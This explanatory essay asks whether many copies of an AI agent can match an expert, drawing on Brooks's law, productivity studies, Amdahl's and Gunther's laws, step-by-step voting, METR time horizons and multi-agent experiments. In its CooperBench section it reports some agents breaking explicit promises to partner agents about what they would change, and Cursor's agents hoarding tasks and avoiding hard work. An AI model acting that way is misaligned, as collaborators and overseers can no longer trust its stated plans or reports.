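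Brooks blamed the loss of "conceptual integrity", the consistency of a system that reflects one set of ideas. He thought that to achieve it, one person, or a very few who agree, had to design the system. But a few people would take too long to build a very large system. Brooks calculated that a team of ten would have needed about ten years to produce OS/360, even if each member was seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer and easier communication raised the team's output another sevenfold.

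To combine a single design with many workers, Brooks adopted Harlan Mills's proposal for a "surgical team" of ten. One excellent programmer, the surgeon, designs, writes, tests and documents the program. A copilot knows all the code and discusses the design with the surgeon, who makes the decisions. The other members include an editor, a tester, a clerk who keeps the records, a toolsmith who builds software tools, and a "language lawyer" who knows the finer points of the programming language. If 200 people work in 20 such teams, only the 20 surgeons have to coordinate their designs, so there are 190 pairs instead of the 19,900 among all 200 people. A system architect designs the whole and keeps the surgeons' parts consistent.

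Brooks cites only one small trial of the surgical team, which went extremely well. The surgeon needs great talent and ten years' experience, so the team gets more out of an expert but still needs one.

### How much programmers differ

The case for building a team around one person is stronger if the best programmers are much better than the rest. Brooks relied on an experiment reported in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to solve algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. The slowest programmer spent 170 hours debugging the algebra program and the fastest spent six, a ratio of 28 to 1. The ratio for writing it was 16 to 1.

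The famous 28 to 1 figure compares people who worked under different conditions. Some debugged at a computer terminal, while others waited two hours for each set of results. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found that the ratio falls to 14 to 1 among people who worked under the same conditions, and to 9.5 to 1 after excluding programmers who used assembly language, a low-level language that makes the task harder. The ratio between the slowest and fastest person is also a poor measure because it tends to grow as more people take part.

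Prechelt preferred to compare typical members of the slower and faster halves. In data from 61 experiments, the slower one usually took about twice as long. Jørgensen (2023), in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, found a similar difference on 21 programming tasks, where the more productive half of the developers were 2.44 times as productive as the other half. The distribution also had a long upper tail of developers who were far more productive than most. Jørgensen cites records from one company where the most productive quarter of almost 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years, although some of the others worked only part-time on the software.

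Researchers still disagree about whether good programmers are ten times as productive as bad ones. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls the tenfold difference one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. Nichols (2020), in *The End of the Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity*, argues that such claims are misleading and that no programmers appear to be inherently far better than others. Part of the disagreement is about whom to compare, since the best programmer can be ten times as productive as the worst even if the top half is only twice as productive as the bottom half.

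These ratios mainly measure speed, which matters when deciding how many copies to use. If a job divides well, three slow workers can match a colleague who is twice as fast, but they may not match one who produces a better design. Design quality was the problem with the OS/360 specifications. Jørgensen required every solution to reach an acceptable standard, so the data don't show how far the best programmers' work exceeded it.

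### Output per person in open-source projects

Open-source software projects publish a record of every change to their code, so researchers can compare teams of very different sizes. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) analysed 201 projects with more than 100,000 developers in total. It counted everyone who contributed code during a 42-week period as a team member. After allowing for how members worked together, it found that doubling the team size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in average output per member.

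The team's total output still rises in that case. Twice as many people, each producing 70% to 78% as much, produce 40% to 56% more in total. If the same pattern held for ten doublings, a team about 1,000 times as large would produce roughly 29 to 85 times as much, so most of the extra people's potential output would be lost.

Gote and colleagues also found that developers produced less when a larger share of their changes were to other people's code. This fits Brooks's argument, since someone who changes a colleague's code first has to understand it. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, so it is a poor predictor of how any particular team will perform.

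Didier Sornette and colleagues reported that output grew faster than team size in 104 of 164 open-source projects, but Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found that it grew more slowly in all 58 projects they studied. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, later attributed the difference to the choice of projects, because Scholtes's group had studied only projects with more than 50 developers, while most of Sornette's were smaller.

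*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed faster-than-proportional growth. With Scholtes's method, 130 of the 159 Sornette projects it could be applied to showed slower-than-proportional growth. The difference in results therefore came more from the methods than from the choice of projects.

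Both methods had a bias. Sornette's seems to have left out periods in which team size and output had no clear relationship, which made growth look faster. Scholtes's included each project's first days online, when a small team may upload a lot of code it wrote earlier and so look more productive than it is. After Gut and Goldman corrected for these biases, Sornette's method still found faster-than-proportional growth in about 85% of all the projects, compared with 37% for Scholtes's.

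Sornette's method also leaves the direction of cause and effect unclear. It counts the people active in each five-day period, and a busy week before a release could both attract more contributors and lead each of them to do more. Even the software that extracts the records can affect the results. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated three studies of software projects with four extraction tools, and the conclusion of one study changed depending on the tool.

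The study by Gote and colleagues is the most convincing of these because it sampled teams across the whole range of sizes and used eight measures of output. It supports diminishing returns but doesn't directly test Brooks's law, which concerns the months after new people join a late project, when they still need training. These studies instead compare teams of different sizes.

The success of large open-source projects is weak evidence that, contrary to Brooks, thousands of equal contributors could design a system together, because contributors do very unequal amounts of work. One project in Scholtes's sample had 4,107 contributors, but Maillart and Sornette note that in open-source projects a core team can write up to 90% of the code, while many other people contribute only once. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, which found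 higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work and the others helped occasionally, an arrangement that resembles a surgical team.

### Amdahl's and Gunther's laws

Computer engineers had the same problem with processors. In 1967, the IBM computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that some steps of a program have to run one after another, and that extra processors can't speed those steps up. If a share σ of the work is sequential and the rest divides perfectly, N workers are faster than one by a factor of

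speedup = N / (1 + σ(N − 1))

This factor can never exceed 1/σ. Suppose one worker would take 100 days to do a job, and 10% of the work has to happen in sequence. Ten workers finish in 19 days, because the sequential part still takes ten days and the rest takes nine. A hundred workers need 10.9 days. No number of workers can finish in less than ten days, so the speedup is never more than tenfold.

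Amdahl's law predicts that extra workers help less and less, but not that they do harm. In the 1990s, however, some servers with 32 processors ran databases more slowly than servers with eight. Whenever one processor changed something in the shared memory, it had to notify the others, and these messages clogged the connection between them. The computer scientist Neil Gunther added a term for this kind of interference:

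speedup = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

κ measures the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. Because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of N, this term eventually outweighs the benefit of more workers. Output peaks at about √((1 − σ)/κ) workers. The table gives the speedup for a job that is 10% sequential.

| Workers | No interference | κ = 0.001% | κ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
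| 10 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With interference between workers (κ) at 0.1%, the best team has 30 workers, and 1,000 workers get less done than one. Reducing κ a hundredfold raises the best team size to 300 but the maximum speedup only from 6.3 to 9.4, because the sequential part of the work still limits it.

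The person in charge of AI agents can cause both costs. In *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer who runs four coding agents on four separate projects applies Gunther's formula to this setup. The programmer estimates σ at 12%, for planning and reviewing the agents' work, and sets κ at 3.2%, for switching attention between projects. The formula then gives a speedup of 2.29 with four agents and 2.20 with eight, peaking at about five. The essay reports no trial with eight agents, so the slowdown is a prediction. It also depends heavily on κ, which is hard to measure.

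### Which costs remain for AI copies

Of the extra work created by dividing a project, training shrinks the most when the workers are copies of one agent. Copies start with the same general knowledge, and an operator can brief them all at once without taking an experienced worker off the job. Suppose the workers in Brooks's late project are copies and the two newcomers start useful work immediately. Five workers can do the remaining nine person-months in 1.8 months and finish 3.8 months after the start, just inside the deadline. They still miss it if dividing the work again adds more than one person-month.

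But copies need briefing more often than people do. A programmer who has spent a year on a project remembers why the team made its decisions, including reasons nobody wrote down, while a new copy remembers none of this. Wes McKinney, a software developer who works with several coding agents at once, describes them as a team with no persistent memory and no shared understanding of the system. An operator can partly fix this by keeping good notes for every new copy to read. However, the notes take up some of the limited text each copy can work with at once, and on a large project no copy can take in everything.

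Work is in some respects easier to redivide among copies of an AI agent than among people. An operator can stop a copy, save its notes and give its task to another without a dispute over who owns the work. The operator can also start with as many copies as the job can use, instead of adding more after it falls behind. But the job limits how many copies can work independently. If a program has only 12 parts that can be built separately, a thirteenth copy can only check or repeat the others' work. Finding those parts is a design task that a mediocre agent may do badly.

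Copies communicate faster than people, but each copy still has to read the messages it receives. Making one of 50 copies the coordinator reduces the lines of communication from 1,225 to 49, but all 49 run to the coordinator, whose context window may fill up. The coordinator can ask for shorter reports, but these may omit a detail that another copy needs.

Conflicting changes remain a problem even when messages are instant. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* gives the example of two agents that change a shared part of a program in different ways. Separate working copies of the code stop the agents from overwriting each other, but somebody still has to reconcile the two versions later. The essay recommends giving the work to one agent, or doing it in sequence, when two agents would have to communicate often.

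Contract review has a similar difficulty. Suppose ten copies each read 30 pages of a 300-page contract. A definition on page 12 may make a guarantee on page 240 much more dangerous, but no copy reads both pages. Having every copy read the whole contract solves this, but it returns the operator to repeated attempts and saves no reading time.

A coherent design is probably the hardest thing to preserve. Copies of one model may have similar habits, which helps a little, but they can still make different choices where several designs would work. McKinney reports that separate agent sessions can produce contradictory plans, which a person then has to reconcile. The agents also added unnecessary code, which later sessions began to struggle with as the projects approached 100,000 lines. McKinney concludes that deciding what to build and what to leave out still limits the quality of software, even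 when writing code costs almost nothing. This is one developer's experience, and McKinney accepts that better models may soon make these problems seem outdated.

Others expect a much larger gain from adding agents. The essay on adding agents cites a March 2026 interview in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, described a future company of 75,000 employees with 100 AI agents each, or 7.5 million in all. Whether output would grow with the number of agents depends on how much of the employees' attention they need. By Amdahl's law, 100 agents do 50 times the work of one only if about 1% of the work is sequential, even if the agents don't interfere with each other. An employee who has to plan and check 12% of the work, as the essay's author does, can't get more than about eight times one agent's output. Huang's ratio is therefore more plausible for many small, separate tasks than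 for one large program.

A surgical team suits copies well, because they can test, edit, keep records and build tools while one person, the surgeon, controls the design. The surgeon could also be an agent, which would keep the design consistent but limit its quality to what that agent can produce. It might take less of an expert's time to have ten copies each draft a design and let the expert choose one before the other copies start building. If designing and checking take the expert ten days on a job that would otherwise take 100, the copies can save up to 90 days of the expert's time, but the client still has to hire the expert for those ten.

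## Allowing for long chains of dependent steps

Even when a good design tells each worker what to build, many jobs are still a long series of steps, each using the result of the last. An agent that rarely makes a mistake can fail at such a job nearly every time. Extra copies can sometimes solve this problem completely, unlike a shortage of hours.

### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils everything after it. The agent completes 100 steps with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, and 1,000 steps with probability 0.004%. This calculation applies the multiplication in Kremer's O-ring model to one agent's successive steps.

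The operator can fix this by running three copies at every step and passing on whichever answer at least two give. That answer is wrong only if two or more copies are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03% of the time. The chance of completing 100 steps rises to 97%.

| Copies voting at each step | Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
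|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | practically 0% | 69 steps |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 5% | 2,300 steps |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 91% | 70,000 steps |

The operator has to take a vote at each step. Running three complete chains of 100 steps and voting only on the final results takes the same amount of work, but at least two of the chains are right only 30% of the time, which is less often than a single chain is right.

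A reliable test after each step helps even a very weak agent. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the agent succeeds at each one half the time. Without tests, it would need about a million attempts at the whole job to get one success. If a test shows after each step whether the work is sound, the agent can repeat only the failed steps and would need about 40 attempts at individual steps.

Voting requires answers that the operator can compare. Two copies may give the same number or chess move, but if each writes 200 lines of code, the lines will almost never match. The steps therefore have to be small, unless each has its own test. The copies' errors also have to be unrelated. If one step misleads the agent 60% of the time, a majority of three gets that step wrong 65% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds at most 35% of the time, however reliable the other steps are. Somebody also has to know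 how to divide the job into steps.

### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied this repair when computers depended on vacuum tubes, which often failed. His 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* describes a design that sends each signal along several lines. A component called a majority organ outputs the value that most of its inputs carry.

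Von Neumann allowed for a majority organ that fails too. If three inputs are each wrong with probability η, independently, and the organ reverses its output with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The result can't be more reliable than the organ itself, however good the inputs are. If ε is below one in six, repeated voting can stop errors from accumulating along the chain. Above that level, the output gets closer to a coin toss as the chain grows.

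A computer can count identical answers from AI copies with almost no errors. But if another model has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, that model can make mistakes when counting the votes. If it picks the wrong answer on 0.5% of steps, the chance of completing the 100-step job falls from 97% to 59%.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but beyond that their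 success rate fell to zero.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, assigns every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The copy receives the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the new position, which the software passes to the next copy. No copy receives the full history of the puzzle. A single agent would accumulate text as it worked, which tends to make models less reliable. With MAKER, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the puzzle grew.

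For each move, the software collects answers until one has three more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

GPT-4.1 mini made an error on roughly one move in 1,000. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. A lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs need very little extra voting per step.

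The software also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Very long answers usually came from copies whose reasoning had become confused and repetitive, and about 10% of those answers were wrong. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the cases where voting can select a wrong answer.

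MAKER solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least 3.1 million answers, and the first three votes settled the great majority of moves. The answers ran from about 256 tokens to the limit of 750, so at the 2025 list price of $1.60 per million tokens, the output would have cost between $1,300 and $3,800. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors per move, but it was more expensive and would still have needed at least one answer for each of the million moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that it would have cost more in total.

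One move took 18 votes. Some copies read the list of disks on one peg backwards and treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. These copies chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes.

The method also depends on dividing the puzzle into very small steps. When a copy makes several moves at once, its whole sequence has to match another copy's for their votes to count together. By the paper's formula for total computation, an agent that is right on 99% of moves needs about 2.7 times as much computation when each copy makes 100 moves as when each makes one, and about 23,000 times as much when each makes 1,000.

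### When nobody supplies the steps

One objection is that the puzzle came with its steps already worked out. The instructions told each copy to move the smallest disk clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. A few lines of code can follow that procedure perfectly at almost no cost. No copy had to work out which questions to ask, which is largely what a client pays a tax lawyer to do.

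Meyerson and colleagues accept this. They wanted to test execution (carrying out a plan) separately from insight (devising one), and they note that models often suggest the same procedure when they aren't given it. The puzzle is also convenient because every move has exactly one right answer, the moves are about equally hard, and the entire position fits into a list of 20 numbers, which one copy can pass to the next without losing anything.

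A smaller experiment let the copies do some of the planning. Some proposed ways to split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system correctly solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. But the model's training data surely included ways of splitting up multiplication, which schools have taught for centuries. These experiments are strong evidence that a small model can carry out a very long procedure, but only weak evidence that many copies of it could invent one.

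### Factored cognition

Some researchers think that people could divide expert reasoning in much the same way. Ought (2018), a research organisation, gave the name "factored cognition" to answering hard questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the overall problem. For example, a worker should be able to solve one piece of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem or even knowing that it concerns physics.

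Part of the motivation was AI safety. It is much easier to record ten minutes of a person's work and train a model to imitate it than to do the same with ten years of work. If ten-minute pieces can add up to expert work, developers could build a very capable system from copies that each do something modest and easy to inspect. If they can't, a system built this way would be weaker than its competitors, and developers would have a reason to choose less cautious designs.

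Ought built an app called Mosaic, in which a question branches into sub-questions and each participant sees only one of them. It also began an experiment called Relay to find out how people divide up problems when the software doesn't impose a structure (Ought, 2018).

### Programmers in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the results of Relay, which ran from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles that one of them could have solved alone in 20 to 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a shared code editor, then handed both to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. The players started 40 problems and solved four.

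That score may understate how well the method works. The players spent 48 hours in total, averaging 72 minutes per problem, and 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer. One person who stopped after the same amount of time would also have left many of the problems unsolved. Goldhaber and Evans ran no proper comparison with people working alone, and the players had little practice at dividing problems for strangers.

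The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem and didn't solve it. One line of their code contained a bug, which was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and nobody could do that in ten minutes and still have time to search.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading one took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some used their turns to tidy the document.

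Reading time has a large effect when turns are short. Suppose a problem needs 85 minutes of work from someone who already understands it. If each player spends five minutes of a ten-minute turn catching up, the relay takes 17 players. If catching up takes eight minutes, the relay takes 43 players, and if catching up takes all ten, the relay never finishes.

AI copies lose much less time at a handover than people do because they can read ten pages in seconds. But they still lose whatever the notes leave out, such as a hunch about where the bug might be. Relay is therefore a poor guide to how fast copies would work, but it helps identify jobs they would struggle to hand over. The Towers of Hanoi can pass from copy to copy without loss because the position of the disks contains everything the next copy needs.

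### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating its success rate to task length.

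In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and attributed the horizon's growth mainly to better reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting matters because an agent that repairs an error can still complete the chain. An agent that errs on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if it repairs none of its errors, and a 61% chance if it notices and repairs half of them.

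*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements that November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

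The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR (2026) reported that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set, and that the other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026) calculates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

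Horizons are also much shorter on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Faisal puts the resulting horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

An agent's horizon is shorter than the headline figure when a client wants an expert's reliability. If an agent with a 40-hour horizon were equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, it would match the lawyer's 95% reliability in the contract example only on tasks of up to about three hours.

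### Whether more copies lengthen the horizon

METR's definition of a long task excludes the jobs where adding workers helps most easily. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could do them at once. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

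On tasks like that, repeating the whole job mostly raises the success rate within the existing horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Several attempts and a perfect verifier would therefore raise its success rate from about one half to about two thirds. Failing a task six times doesn't prove that the model would always fail it, so many more attempts might add a few successes.

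This would lengthen the horizon somewhat. Suppose a single attempt succeeds a third of the time on tasks twice as long, and repetition again adds a sixth. The pool would then succeed on half of those tasks, which doubles the horizon. At the current pace, new models double it in under four months, without needing a verifier.

Voting during the job could help far more. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant failure rate would succeed at each hour of work 98.3% of the time. If three copies could vote after every hour, the horizon would grow to about 790 hours, or 20 working weeks. The Towers of Hanoi experiment shows that such gains are possible. Voting and splitting the task into very small steps took a small model from failing short puzzles to making a million correct moves.

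Three copies that each spend an hour on a software project will produce three different programs, though, and a majority vote can't choose among them. The operator needs a test for each stage, and it must catch mistakes that would otherwise appear only later. The GPT-5 results also contradict the assumption of a constant failure rate, because failures were concentrated on particular tasks.

An operator can get some idea of what extra copies would achieve by looking at where attempts fail. If they fail at different stages, the agent can probably do every stage, and checks between stages should let it finish longer jobs. If they all fail at the same stage, the operator should give that stage to a stronger model or a person.

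## Testing the estimate against teams of AI agents

If the reasoning so far is right, extra copies should help when a job divides into separate parts that someone can check, but help little when each step depends on the previous one. Since late 2025, researchers have run teams of AI agents in controlled experiments and on large projects, one of which used 1,000 agents. The experiments are better evidence of when a team beats a single agent, while the projects are better evidence of how far a large team can get.

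### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the software combined their results. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned work and checked the results. In a decentralised team, the agents exchanged messages directly, and a hybrid team had both a coordinator and direct messages. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software repairs and command-line work. The study tested 260 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All had the same instructions, tools and computing budget, so the members of a team had to share the computation that a single agent could use alone.

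Results varied widely between tasks. A centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, and an independent team scored 70% lower on the planning game. These changes are relative, so if a single agent completed 30 tasks out of 100, the centralised team would complete about 54 and the independent team nine.

Financial questions divide easily, because different agents can look up different figures at the same time. In the planning game, each move has to satisfy conditions that earlier moves created, and all four kinds of team did at least 39% worse than one agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the shared token budget. Messages use up tokens that a single agent would have spent on reasoning, and they leave out much of what the sender knows. Teams also struggled for the same reason with work that required many different tools. On web research, where agents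 can explore separate leads, decentralised teams did 9.2% better than one agent.

Once a single agent could complete about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents tended to lower the score. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of their paper, that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of validation configurations on two sets of computing tasks. They present the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between a team and a single agent, and don't claim it holds everywhere.

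Mediocre agents are the most likely to fall below the threshold, so they may gain from working in teams. But a large relative gain on a low score can still leave a team far behind an expert. In the example above, the better team completes 54 tasks, while a specialist might complete 95.

Mistakes also spread more in independent teams than in centralised ones. By the researchers' measure, which uses records of the agents' steps, independent teams multiplied errors 17.2-fold because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. The central check in centralised teams cut that figure by about three quarters, to 4.4-fold.

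These patterns are too loose for precise forecasts, because the statistical model behind them explains only 37% of the variation in performance. The model in an earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which covered 180 configurations on four sets of tasks, explained 52%, so the fit became worse when the researchers added more kinds of work. The model is better at ranking arrangements, and it picked the best one for 87% of the configurations that the researchers had held back to test it.

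Equal budgets are a fair way to compare forms of organisation, but an operator with 1,000 copies usually uses a far larger budget than an operator with one. A team that loses to a single agent on the same budget might still win with 20 times as much. The experiment is good evidence that splitting a fixed budget among several agents often wastes part of it, but weaker evidence about what a team could do with a much larger budget.

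### Sharing a program or a set of data

Two agents can interfere with each other's work even on a small job. For *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two compatible features that often affect the same code. In one condition, a single agent wrote both features. In the other, two agents wrote one each in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two agents' changes and ran the tests for both features.

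Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both features. The total amount of work was the same, so the difference came from splitting it between two agents. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Messages between the agents prevented many clashes in which both edited the same lines, but didn't raise the success rate. Some messages were vague or wrong, or arrived after the other agent had made its choice. Some agents broke explicit promises about what they would change. Others were wrong about their partner's work, and overwrote code that they expected to merge cleanly.

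An operator would have no reason to divide jobs this small, since one agent can handle both features. The test is useful because it measures what happens where features built by different agents meet in a larger program, and a large project has many such boundaries.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, studied tasks in which no agent has all the data. They divided a set of numbers or other data among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages until every agent could report the correct answer. On the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can summarise its share and one agent can combine the summaries. The hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole set, may require information to pass between any two agents.

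Teams of two GPT-OSS-120B agents had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent that had all the data. Teams of 50 had success rates 80% to 100% lower on the medium and hard tasks. Teams of 100 agents using DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models, still succeeded more than 40% of the time on the easiest tasks, but no team of 50 or more succeeded on the hardest tasks.

The agents usually communicated enough. On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek's teams scored 88% for partly correct answers but only 62% for complete success, so most of the necessary information had reached the agents, but they failed to combine it correctly. The scoring also made the task conjunctive, meaning that one agent's wrong answer made the whole team fail. In practice, an operator would need only one agent to report the right answer. The amount of data also grew with the team, so larger teams had larger problems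 to solve.

These results support the earlier advice about the 300-page contract. If one agent can read the whole contract, splitting it among ten copies will probably make the review worse.

### Five large projects

Some of the most ambitious projects have nevertheless succeeded with many agents. The table describes five of them.

| Project | Agents | Model | Time | Cost | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
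| Web browser, January 2026 | Hundreds | A mix, including GPT-5.2 | Nearly a week | – | Engineers designed the agents' roles and instructions | A proof of concept |
| C compiler, February 2026 | 16 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher wrote the tests and tools | Builds the Linux kernel, with gaps |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Dozens | A research model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | 11 days | About $300,000 | A researcher occasionally set priorities | Complete checked proof |
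| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens | AxiomProver, a multi-agent system | 24 days | – | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents | Complete checked proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | 1,000 | An early version of Claude Fable 5.2 | 28.7 hours | About $80,000 | None during the run, but a list of milestones and 47 proved results beforehand | Complete checked proof, one seventh as long |

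The costs of the two Fermat projects are estimated by multiplying the number of tokens the agents wrote by the list prices in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, which are $50 per million tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Including the tokens the agents read would raise the costs, possibly by a lot, since the agents in the compiler project read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote.

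### How 16 agents got stuck on one bug

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an attempt to have 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The goal was a compiler that could build the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agents had equal status and no coordinator. Each agent chose whatever seemed the most obvious next problem and reserved it by writing a file to a shared folder. After solving it, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' and began a new session. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, at about $10 each.

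Carlini spent most of his effort on tests, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were faulty. He also instructed the agents to keep detailed notes for later sessions. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features as they added new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block such changes.

At first, there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. Having 16 agents didn't help with the Linux kernel, because compiling it was one giant task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

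Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people have been improving for decades. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the agents' share of the files. If it didn't, the test could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so finding them required a further search for such pairs.

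In Steiner's terms, Carlini had turned a unitary task into a divisible one. But the idea came from a person, and it depended on having a finished compiler to compare with, which a team building something truly new wouldn't have.

The finished compiler can build a bootable kernel for three kinds of processor, although for one of them it needs GCC for an early stage of start-up. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Carlini considered the compiler's own code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. He tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but didn't fully succeed. He estimated that doing the work by hand would have cost many times more, so the team was cheaper than an expert but didn't match one on quality.

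### Why Cursor separated planners from workers

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, also used agents of equal status in its first experiments with large projects. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents reserved tasks in a shared file but often kept them too long or failed to release them. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

Cursor then dropped the reservations. Agents could read the file freely, but the software rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for making a whole feature work, and the project went for long periods without progress.

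Equal agents probably did better on the compiler because the tests had already divided the work into hundreds of small problems, each with a clear end. When the work isn't already divided, somebody has to decide what the parts are, and Brooks wanted to give that design work to one person or a very few.

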